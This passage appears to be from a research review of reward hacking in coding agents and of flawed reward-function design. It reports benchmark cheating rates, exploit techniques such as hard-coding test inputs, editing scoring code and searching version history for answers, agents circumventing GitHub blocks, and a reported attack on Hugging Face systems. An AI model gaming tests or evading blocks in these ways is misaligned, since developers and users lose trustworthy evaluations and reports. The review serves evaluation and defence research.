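SpecBench's finding that stronger models hack less is partly built into its measure, the gap between visible and hidden test scores. Visible scores are close to 100% for nearly all models, so the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden score. Suppose a weak model passes 98% of the visible tests and 58% of the hidden ones, while a strong model passes 98% and 88%, giving gaps of 40 and 10 points. The weak model may have memorised tests, or it may have tried to write the full program and produced parts that don't work together. SpecBench counts both as reward hacking, so stronger models appear to hack less partly because they write better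 software.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025) gives a reason to distinguish the two. It checked submissions to programming problems in three ways: running hidden tests, using a language model as a judge, and looking for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two widely used coding agents, both cheated explicitly.

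SpecBench offers better evidence on the amount of search, because Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap as agents revised their programs. More revision did not close the gap, and in several settings it widened, especially among the worst cases. The effect depended on how the search chose which version to keep. With Codex, the gap was largest when the search always kept the version with the best visible score, while with OpenCode, an open-source agent, it was largest with a branching search that explored several versions. So within one benchmark, a more capable model reduced the gap and a longer search often increased it. Both count as stronger search, and the toy model allows them to have opposite effects. The better model seems to have raised h far more than e, whereas extra revisions against the same visible tests often improved the score without improving the program's design.

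### Harder versions of the same tasks

Task difficulty could explain why studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Any given task is easier for a stronger model, so the model should need to cheat on it less often, but developers and evaluators keep giving stronger models harder tasks.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested the effect of difficulty directly by giving 13 models standard and hard versions of multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. The hard version had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but allowed the same shortcuts. Honest solutions typically took 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. An automatic check of the logs flagged exploits such as reading the grader's files, inventing intermediate results or editing the scoring code.

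| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, and the simple average doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Two models that had not cheated on the standard tasks cheated on the hard ones, though Thaman notes that neither increase is statistically significant alone. The smallest rates look odd, because he ran ten instances of each six-step job per model, so a single exploit would be more than 1% of the results for that job, yet he reports non-zero rates as low as 0.3%. The consistent rise across models is better evidence than any single small rate.

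Exploits also became more common when Thaman chained steps together, with a sharp jump at five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman thinks the agents cheated more because they could no longer verify their own work. A longer chain also gives an agent more chances to cheat, but that alone would produce a steady increase rather than a jump.

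In *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), attempts to find the answer were likewise concentrated on the hardest problems. SpecBench's gap grew with program size, by about 27 percentage points among the worst tenth of cases for every tenfold increase in code, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Harder tasks don't always lead to more cheating. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models LiveCodeBench problems with one incorrect test. Of the eight settings, the easy problems were among the three with the most cheating, and the hard problems were not. To cheat successfully, a program had to pass the incorrect test and all the correct ones, so a model that couldn't solve a hard problem probably couldn't cheat on it successfully either. Difficulty increases cheating when the shortcut avoids the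 hard part, as it does when an agent copies an answer.

Difficulty also explains little of the variation in exploit rates between models on the same tasks. In Thaman's standard tasks, o3 succeeded 87.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%, so the tasks were about equally hard for both. But o3 had an exploit rate of 11.8%, while Opus 4.5's was zero. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rate is only about 0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

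### Training that raises or lowers propensity

Differences in training explain these cases better. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks, such as recording sales or answering customers. The developers had used many coding problems in training, so the models may have learned to cheat during it, or training may have made them more inclined to cheat even if they hadn't cheated during it. The models in each pair also differed in ability, since the first sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

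Thaman reports a much larger difference between DeepSeek-V3, at 0.6%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at 13.9%. Both started from the same base model, but R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on imitating good answers. The comparison therefore changes two things at once. Rogero cites a third kind of evidence, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who tracked o3 through training. When the grading algorithm and human instructions conflicted, o3 tended to follow the grader, and did so increasingly as training went on.

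Giving a finished model more time to reason affected cheating less than training did. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning. Longer reasoning is a form of stronger search, so these results weakly support the idea that stronger search increases cheating.

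Other training can make models less inclined to cheat, which would explain why Zhong and colleagues found less cheating in newer Claude models. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks. Every model tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. AISI thinks developers' training methods, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 475 runs each. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

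The newest results show that a strong model can cheat very rarely, and capability alone would not explain how the models rank. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, tests 20 models on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places, and some open models were among the worst, though SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse.

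The 0.8% rate measures Astra's propensity in these scenarios, not its ability to find loopholes. Measuring that ability requires having a model attack a verifier directly, as researchers have done with two models on a single test suite. A model's propensity can also be low on some tasks but not on others. Rogero describes an experiment in which Anthropic used human feedback to train a model that had learned to reward hack. The training removed the resulting bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from complex tasks. Thaman's two well-behaved Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

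### What counts as cheating

Studies also disagree because they count different things.

| Source | What counts as cheating | Trend in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing a test that contradicts the instructions | Up, except among Claude models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing visible tests but failing hidden ones | Down |
| Thaman | Any of six behaviours in the logs, even with a correct answer | No clear trend |
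| AISI | Any attempt outside the task's scope or rules | No clear trend |
| Gray Swan | Fooling the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | Some of the strongest models are lowest |

o3's cheating rate varied widely with the tasks it was given. It was 1% to 2% across METR's two collections of tasks, but close to 100% on one task in them. It was 12% on Thaman's standard tasks and 49% on the contradictory version of SWE-bench. The ranking of models also changes from one test to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the two models that cheated least in the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, yet it cheated more than the newer Claude models in ImpossibleBench. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate METR had seen on its software tasks but an unremarkable rate in AISI's tests.

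Retrieving a known answer is the hardest behaviour to classify. In June 2026 Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems. According to Rogero, the auditing model judged that 63% of the successful fixes came from a known solution that the agent had looked up. Finding and applying an existing fix is usually good programming, but it defeats the purpose of a benchmark meant to measure whether the agent can work out the fix. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models, but a trend in retrieval may have little to do with a trend in editing tests or faking results. Gray Swan's definition also covers a different kind of behaviour. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

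The cheating rate also depends on whether it is calculated as a share of successes or of all attempts. Cursor's 63% is a share of successes. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks and passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of attempts were honest passes. Cheats therefore made up 37% of passes and about 15% of attempts. The share of passes is the relevant figure for a user who sees only successful work.

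Most of these studies rely on automatic detectors, which miss some cheating. Language models that reviewed the ImpossibleBench transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. Asking models about their own cheating doesn't solve this problem, since AISI found that they described it as wrong less than half the time. If more capable models also cheat in ways that are harder to spot, a drop in the measured cheating rate could partly reflect worse detection.

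Different definitions of cheating can therefore explain why SpecBench and ImpossibleBench point in opposite directions, since SpecBench counts poor programs as cheating and ImpossibleBench can't be passed without cheating. Both o3 and Opus 4.5 faced the same tasks and the same detector, so definitions can't explain a difference like theirs. Training is the most likely explanation. Task difficulty best explains why the same model cheats on some tasks but not others.

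### Better instructions and blocked routes

METR's prompts made little difference, but other instructions have sometimes worked much better. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. All four told the model not to modify the tests. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt told them to stop if they found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape their code to pass it. This reduced cheating to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On SWE-bench, a similar change of prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

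Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a human helped more there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Agents may cheat partly because they have no other way to finish. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that such an option substantially reduced cheating without eliminating it.

In his strictest prompt, Kouremetis listed banned behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The average propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test.

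Blocking a route outright can have the same result. Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, which worked well against Opus 4.1 because it cheated mainly by editing them. This did not stop models from hard-coding answers or faking comparisons, and OpenAI's models already used a mixture of methods. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also reduced honest performance. Rogero reports that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts code, agents tried to get round the block with other commands. In Gui's experiment, the answer was not available anywhere, yet nearly every model tried to find it. Some searched the project's version history, then its underlying storage, then the rest of the file system. Gui thinks they learned the habit in training environments that did leak answers.

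The most serious example came in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned.

Closing many routes together worked better in Thaman's benchmark. He combined stricter checks on submissions, verification of each step, randomised intermediate outputs and less access to files. The exploit rate fell by 88%, from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The two most effective measures reduced exploits by 42% and 37% when he applied each alone. They would have achieved much less if agents had simply switched to another route whenever he closed one. But the environment gave agents only a limited set of shortcuts, and Thaman's detector recognises only the kinds of exploit that its rules describe, so a new kind could get past both the repairs and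 the detector without raising the measured rate.

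## Human-screened test suites attacked by weaker and stronger models

Ordering a weaker and a stronger model to cheat shows the effect of search strength, because the order largely removes differences in their propensity to cheat. One such experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that professional developers screened before its release, so it also gives some evidence about what human reviewers miss.

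SWE-bench, which supplied the harder tasks in ImpossibleBench, is a collection of real software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, in which someone reports a bug or asks for a change. The reference fix is the solution the project's developers wrote. An agent gets the issue and the old code, and submits a patch, which is a set of edits, without ever seeing the tests. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests that the reference fix made pass and doesn't break the ones that already passed. The developers wrote the new tests to check a fix they could already read, so they had little reason to think about patches designed to pass the tests without fixing the issue.

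### What the developers looked for

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest.

Tests can reject a correct fix, which makes models look worse than they are, or accept a wrong one, which is a loophole. OpenAI was mainly worried about rejected correct fixes, because it believed that SWE-bench underestimated models. In the section on tests in OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, headed "False Negatives", developers had to judge whether "all reasonable solutions to the issue should pass the tests". The instructions have no question about whether a wrong solution could pass too. Developers who noticed weak tests could report them under a final question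 about other major issues. OpenAI's announcement gives easily gamed tests as an example of such an issue, but the instructions don't include that example.

In the announcement's example of a good task, a function in SymPy, an algebra library, crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the new test checks that same expression. A developer gave the test the best possible rating because "It will cover all possible solutions". The test probably does accept every correct solution, but it would presumably also accept a patch that handled only this expression.

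The developers also missed many errors of the kind they were looking for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the 500 Verified tasks, all of which o3 had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers re-examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks), mostly tests that required details or features the issue never mentioned.

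The screening is therefore poor evidence about how well people foresee loopholes when asked to. It also has the same selection problem as the anecdotes about evolution. OpenAI removed the tasks that the developers flagged, so any loophole in the remaining 500 is one they didn't report. But OpenAI published the labels for all the tasks, including the discarded ones. A researcher could attack a sample of the kept and discarded tasks and calculate what share of the hackable ones the developers had flagged.

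### One prompt, two attackers

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked 49 of the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out one whose reference fix failed in the test set-up. Of the 49, 22 came from Astropy, an astronomy library, and 27 from Django, a framework for building websites. For each task, the attacking model received the issue, the new tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which it was told not to use as the exploit. It could propose up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches that the model gave a confidence rating of at least 7 out of 10.

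A passing patch may be correct even if the model was trying to cheat, so Rajan compared the text of each passing patch with the reference fix. For each task, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran this program on the reference fix and on the patches. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference fix on any input.

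Claude Sonnet 4 proposed three patches for one Django task, and all three passed the tests, but only the third was correct. Django could not correctly send binary data from a PostgreSQL database, which arrives in a Python object called a memoryview. The reference fix converts the object to bytes. The first patch always returned the word "memoryview", which the test used as its sample data. The second treated the data as text, so it worked on the test's sample but crashed on most real binary data.

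Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer and stronger model, hacked far more tasks with the same prompt. Its figures in the table are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without the excerpt from the fix | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

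The difference between 22.4% and 57.8% comes almost entirely from ability, because Rajan gave both models the same instruction to cheat, the same tests and the same number of tries. Sonnet 4 might still have scored lower because it refused or held back, but it seems to have complied, since Rajan ran 127 of its patches out of a possible 150. Unprompted cheating doesn't rise so steadily with capability. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that on an earlier version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified, such cheating rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1.

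Sonnet 5.5 found more exploits than Sonnet 4 mostly because it could get a patch to pass on more tasks, about 32 per run against 14. Once a model could pass a task, it usually found an exploit as well. Sonnet 4 did so on 11 of its 14 tasks and Sonnet 5.5 on about 28 of its 32. To fool a test suite, an attacker has to write code that runs, fits into a large project and satisfies every check, and stronger models are better at this.

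Sonnet 5.5 also hacked more tasks when given more attempts. It hacked 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks in each of three runs, but 35 different tasks across all three. The tests were identical throughout, so no single number describes how hackable they are. As Rajan writes, a hackability rate describes the tests and the attacker together. The statement "22% of these tasks are hackable" is therefore incomplete without specifying the attacker.

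### False alarms and valid alternatives

Checking the exploits lowered Sonnet 4's rate. The first version of the audit, in June 2026, reported all 14 tasks that Sonnet 4 had passed as hackable, a rate of 28.6%. On three of them, its only passing patches were copies of the reference fix. Two matched the fix line for line, and the third differed only in writing "return None" instead of "return". The text comparison was enough to remove these three tasks. Running the code identified two more correct patches, including the one for memoryviews, but this did not lower the rate further because both tasks also had a real exploit.

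False alarms were much more common when Rajan withheld the excerpt of the reference fix. Without the excerpt, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches matched the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 with it. When a fix is short, the simplest way to pass the tests is often to solve the problem. The model may also have remembered some of the fixes from its training data. OpenAI had got GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to recall the fixes for two of the tasks in Rajan's sample.

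The attacker that reached the 57.8% rate was therefore unusually well informed. Even the attacker that reached 32.0% had more information than an agent in training, which would not normally see the reference fix or the tests. Sonnet 4 never attacked without the excerpt, so the size of its disadvantage in that condition is unknown.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix isn't necessarily wrong, because an issue often leaves details open. Rajan read all of Sonnet 4's passing patches and found clear hacks on only 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16.3%. No person read Sonnet 5.5's 179 differing patches. The table's last column includes only differences on inputs stated in the issue. This stricter count lowers both models' rates by more than half, but Sonnet 5.5 still hacks between two and three times as many tasks as Sonnet 4. The stricter count can also be too low. It leaves out the patch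 that treats binary data as text, although Rajan noted that it fails on the data the issue is about.

The evidence that the stronger model can exploit more of these tests is therefore good, but the percentages are much less certain. The 49 tasks are the first in the list and come from only two of the 12 projects. The comparison covers only two attackers, both from Anthropic, and the weaker one ran only once. Anthropic's models also wrote the programs that compared patches, which can miss differences. In R2E-Gym, a set of tasks for training coding agents, Sonnet 4 hacked between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks, but Rajan saved too little of the exploit code to check these hacks by running it.

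### Wrong fixes that nobody asked for

Rajan also looked for signs that weak tests benefit ordinary agents, which nobody has told to cheat. Across 134 entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. That gap may not be due to weak tests, because Sonnet 5.5 could hack a task only if it could write a patch that passed, so the hackable tasks were also relatively easy to pass. When the hackable tasks were compared only with other tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, the gap was no larger than chance could explain. Combining all three runs left a statistically significant but modest gap.

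Training data gives more direct evidence. SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks, includes 5,016 trajectories, or records of an agent's attempts, that were used to fine-tune a coding model. Each trajectory was kept because its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Rajan ran 873 of these patches, one per task, all with text that differed from the reference fix. On an input described in the issue, 169 of them gave a different result from the reference fix. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 to be harmless, for instance because they only changed the order of some output, and 18 to be unclear.

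Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same cases without seeing those verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged 32 more to be wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% counting only the cases both models judged wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did. No person checked any of these cases. Some of the wrong fixes were plainly exploits. One detected the random numbers that the tests would generate and returned answers from a stored table. Others look more like unfinished work, such as a patch that loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. The 6.9% therefore measures how often the tests accepted wrong work, and the rate of deliberate cheating is lower.

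The same method gave 5.4% for trajectories from R2E-Gym. Rajan also sampled successful attempts from a newer Nvidia set, in proportion to how many each project had, and the models classified 2.3% as wrong fixes. The fine-tuning in *Countdown-Code* showed that percentages this small could matter, but Rajan doesn't test whether the wrong fixes affected the models trained on them.

### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

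SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, and many of them require changes to several files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of the benchmark. AI audits flagged suspicious tasks, and 23 engineers then spent 404 hours reviewing the flags and correcting the tasks. When one engineer changed an instruction, another had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89.

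Few of these changes dealt with tests that accept wrong fixes. The main defect was a fault in the scoring program or the software environment in 247 of the 480 tasks, and tests that required something missing from the instructions in 141. Insufficient tests were the main defect in only 34. The engineers wrote no new tests, so they discarded 33 of these tasks and added one check to the other. Like the developers in 2024, they mostly removed problems that made correct work fail.

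The team did close several ways of bypassing the tests. Before the repair, one strong model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those once the team blocked GitHub. In the new version, agents can connect only to the model that runs them, and the scoring program applies each patch to a fresh copy of the software. A flaw in the machinery that the tests share can matter more than any individual test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found one that let an agent pass almost every task in SWE-bench Verified without solving it.

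Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, once without seeing the tests and once with them. It hacked 23 of them, and for each one Rajan had an additional test that the reference fix passed and the exploit failed. One exploit was a security option that should have blocked untrusted arguments in general but blocked only the two in the tests. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but the checks could not determine whether it was correct, so this attacker's true rate could be well above 23%. The 23% can't be compared with the 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified, where the attacker had more tries, saw part of the fix and needed only some difference in behaviour to succeed.

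Nobody appears to have run the same attack on the original SWE-bench Pro, so the effect of the repair on attack success is unknown. Two other studies looked for weaknesses in the tests before the repair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main problem for 9.4% of the tasks, while a review by AI agents put the share at 4.1%. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt the tasks normally, then used AI agents to look for requirements that its passing patches violated. The agents found violations in 219 of 751 passing patches, or 29.2%, compared with 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The 29.2% is a share of passing patches from normal attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with Rajan's 23%, which is a share of tasks under attack.

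Simple arithmetic can still give a rough upper limit on the repair's effect. The repair left almost all the tests in the surviving tasks unchanged, so it could reduce exploits of weak tests mainly by discarding tasks. If 23% of the 642 surviving tasks are hackable, that is about 148 tasks. The original rate was then between 20% (148/731), if none of the 89 discarded tasks were hackable, and 32% (237/731), if all of them were. On these assumptions, the repair lowered the rate by at most about nine percentage points. The estimate ignores sampling error and any effect of the edited instructions, and it doesn't cover the routes around the tests that the team closed.

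The same attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8%) in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose creators wrote the tasks and tests from scratch. The rate for the repaired tests was 23%, which suggests that tests written for a benchmark are harder to exploit than tests inherited from old projects. But Yao and colleagues found the opposite order, with violations in 43.5% of passing DeepSWE patches. Rajan also checked 1,344 passing patches from the DeepSWE leaderboard and confirmed that only 12 (0.9%) were wrong.

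Much of the gap between 43.5% and 0.9% probably comes from different criteria for calling a patch wrong. Of Rajan's 1,344 patches, 542, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to Yao and colleagues' 43.5%. Two AI reviewers both marked 47 of these as wrong, and a stricter AI review kept 12, or 0.9% of all the patches. The two studies also used different models and attempts, and neither used human labels, so it isn't clear which figure is more accurate.

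AI reviewers did badly when Rajan could check their work by running the code. In an earlier experiment, Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block its own exploits on SWE-bench Verified, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. In a run without a filter for such faulty tests, an AI judge reported that the new tests had repaired 7 of 8 hackable tasks, but they had repaired only one. For the 23 hacked tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, Rajan ran the tests and kept only those that accepted the reference fix and rejected the exploit. Each of those tests blocks a known exploit, but another exploit could still use the same loophole.

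## Experts who write, check and interpret reward functions

A test suite passes or fails a finished program, but a reward function usually gives points at every step, and the agent learns to maximize the total. To review a reward function before training, a person has to work out how many points each possible behaviour would earn, including behaviours nobody has thought of. The reviewer can miss a flaw, or find one and misjudge whether a trained agent will exploit it. Researchers have studied missed flaws much more than predictions about which flaws agents will exploit.

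### Eight checks for a reward function

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks that can be done mostly by hand, and applied them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers in detail, usually writing to the researchers to learn exactly what reward they had used.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
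|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving, not for an outcome | 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | A clearly worse trip scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 reward functions |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents have a bad habit that the reward encourages | One example, in a racing game |
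| Missing attributes | No term measures an outcome that people care about | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent does well | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward or task | 9 of 10 papers |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the top four checks as a fault in the reward, and a failure on any other check as a warning.

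The 13 papers with shaping gave points for behaviors such as staying in the middle of the lane or overtaking, or took points away for changing lanes. The behaviors they encouraged usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The team studied ten papers in detail, eight of which used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or offered a guarantee like the one potential-based rewards provide.

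To check for learnable loopholes, the designer looks for a bad habit in a trained agent, imagines the same trip without it, and calculates the total reward for both versions. If the trip with the bad habit scores higher, the reward probably encourages it. This is a sensible way to diagnose a problem, but it isn't a design review because it starts after training. The one example came from a racing game in which the car kept to the centre of the track, where the reward was highest, instead of taking the fastest line.

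### How many crashes a reward tolerates

To check whether reward functions rank outcomes as people would, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. But the reward function published with CARLA, a popular driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and deducted only 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. On a 1 km route, they calculated 501 points for the crash, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving safely. Seven of the nine reward functions they could test this way scored the crash above staying parked.

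The other two reward functions put the trips in the right order, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each function would allow. One function, for a car crossing an intersection, gave 1 point for reaching the other side and took away 10 points for a collision and 0.01 points for every 0.2-second step. The team assumed that a safe crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits for the full 20 seconds allowed.

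| Trip | Calculation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |

Let p be the share of safe crossings at which driving and staying parked earn the same average reward. Then

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

so p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Under this reward, driving beats staying parked even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. That is about 5.06 safe crossings per crash, plus half a crossing that ends in the crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward tolerates a collision every 5.56 × 0.02 = 0.11 km. The stricter of the two reward functions tolerates one about every kilometre, which is still roughly 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. They had to guess some of the speeds and distances, but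 no reasonable guess would close a gap that large.

One defence of these rewards is that a heavy crash penalty can teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start training from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually as the agent improves.

They trained no agents, so their checks show which rewards have flaws but not which flaws an agent would exploit. The seven rewards that score a crash above staying parked are hackable by Skalse and colleagues' formal definition, because they rank two behaviours in the wrong order. But under the CARLA reward, a safe arrival earns twice as much as a crash, so an agent that can arrive safely should learn to do so. The wrong order does most harm when the agent drives badly, because the agent then earns more by driving and crashing than by staying parked, so better optimization could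 reduce crashes.

The intersection reward is different, because a very capable agent could still exploit it. Saving one second raises the reward by 0.05 points, and crashing instead of arriving lowers it by 10.9. Crossing a second faster therefore raises the agent's average reward if it causes less than about one extra crash per 220 crossings. This is a prediction about how agents would behave, and the paper doesn't train any to test it.

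Some of the agents trained in the original driving papers crashed often. Most of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied in detail didn't report how much reward their agents earned, so it is unclear whether the crashes came from the reward function or from incomplete learning. The team saw no blatant loopholes in the published results, perhaps because the designers had already removed them by trial and error. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards and found that larger networks lowered the true reward under only five of them.

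### Why judging single steps misleads

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people write reward functions. The 30 participants had all used or studied reinforcement learning, and most were graduate students at American research universities. Each had an hour to write a reward function and choose a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents to see how the agents performed.

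The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The aim is to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible. Each participant's reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

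Even so, 16 of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues calculated a nearly optimal policy for each reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the true aim. This shows what a very strong optimizer would do. Many of the flaws depended on the layout. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards worked, but only 14 did when the two were as far apart as possible. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who happened to get easy layouts might never have seen the problem.

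One participant chose these numbers.

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. The list still looks reasonable, because the best state has the highest reward and the worst has the lowest.

To see why, suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the grid this participant used. The agent has just had a drink and sets off. If it doesn't get thirsty on the way, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. It then eats for ten steps, the average time before thirst returns, and earns 10. It walks back hungry and thirsty and loses 9. The trip earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, while an agent that stays at the water earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. Most trips would go worse than this one, because the chance of reaching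 the food before getting thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39%.

The participant had ranked the states sensibly but hadn't considered how long the agent would spend in each. The reward for being hungry but not thirsty is only 0.3, compared with 1 for the best state, but the agent can collect it on every step without any risk. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged states one at a time in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food, but still gave that state 0.5 points in their own reward function, which failed when food and water were far apart.

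The participants could have avoided these problems by giving 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants added something to it.

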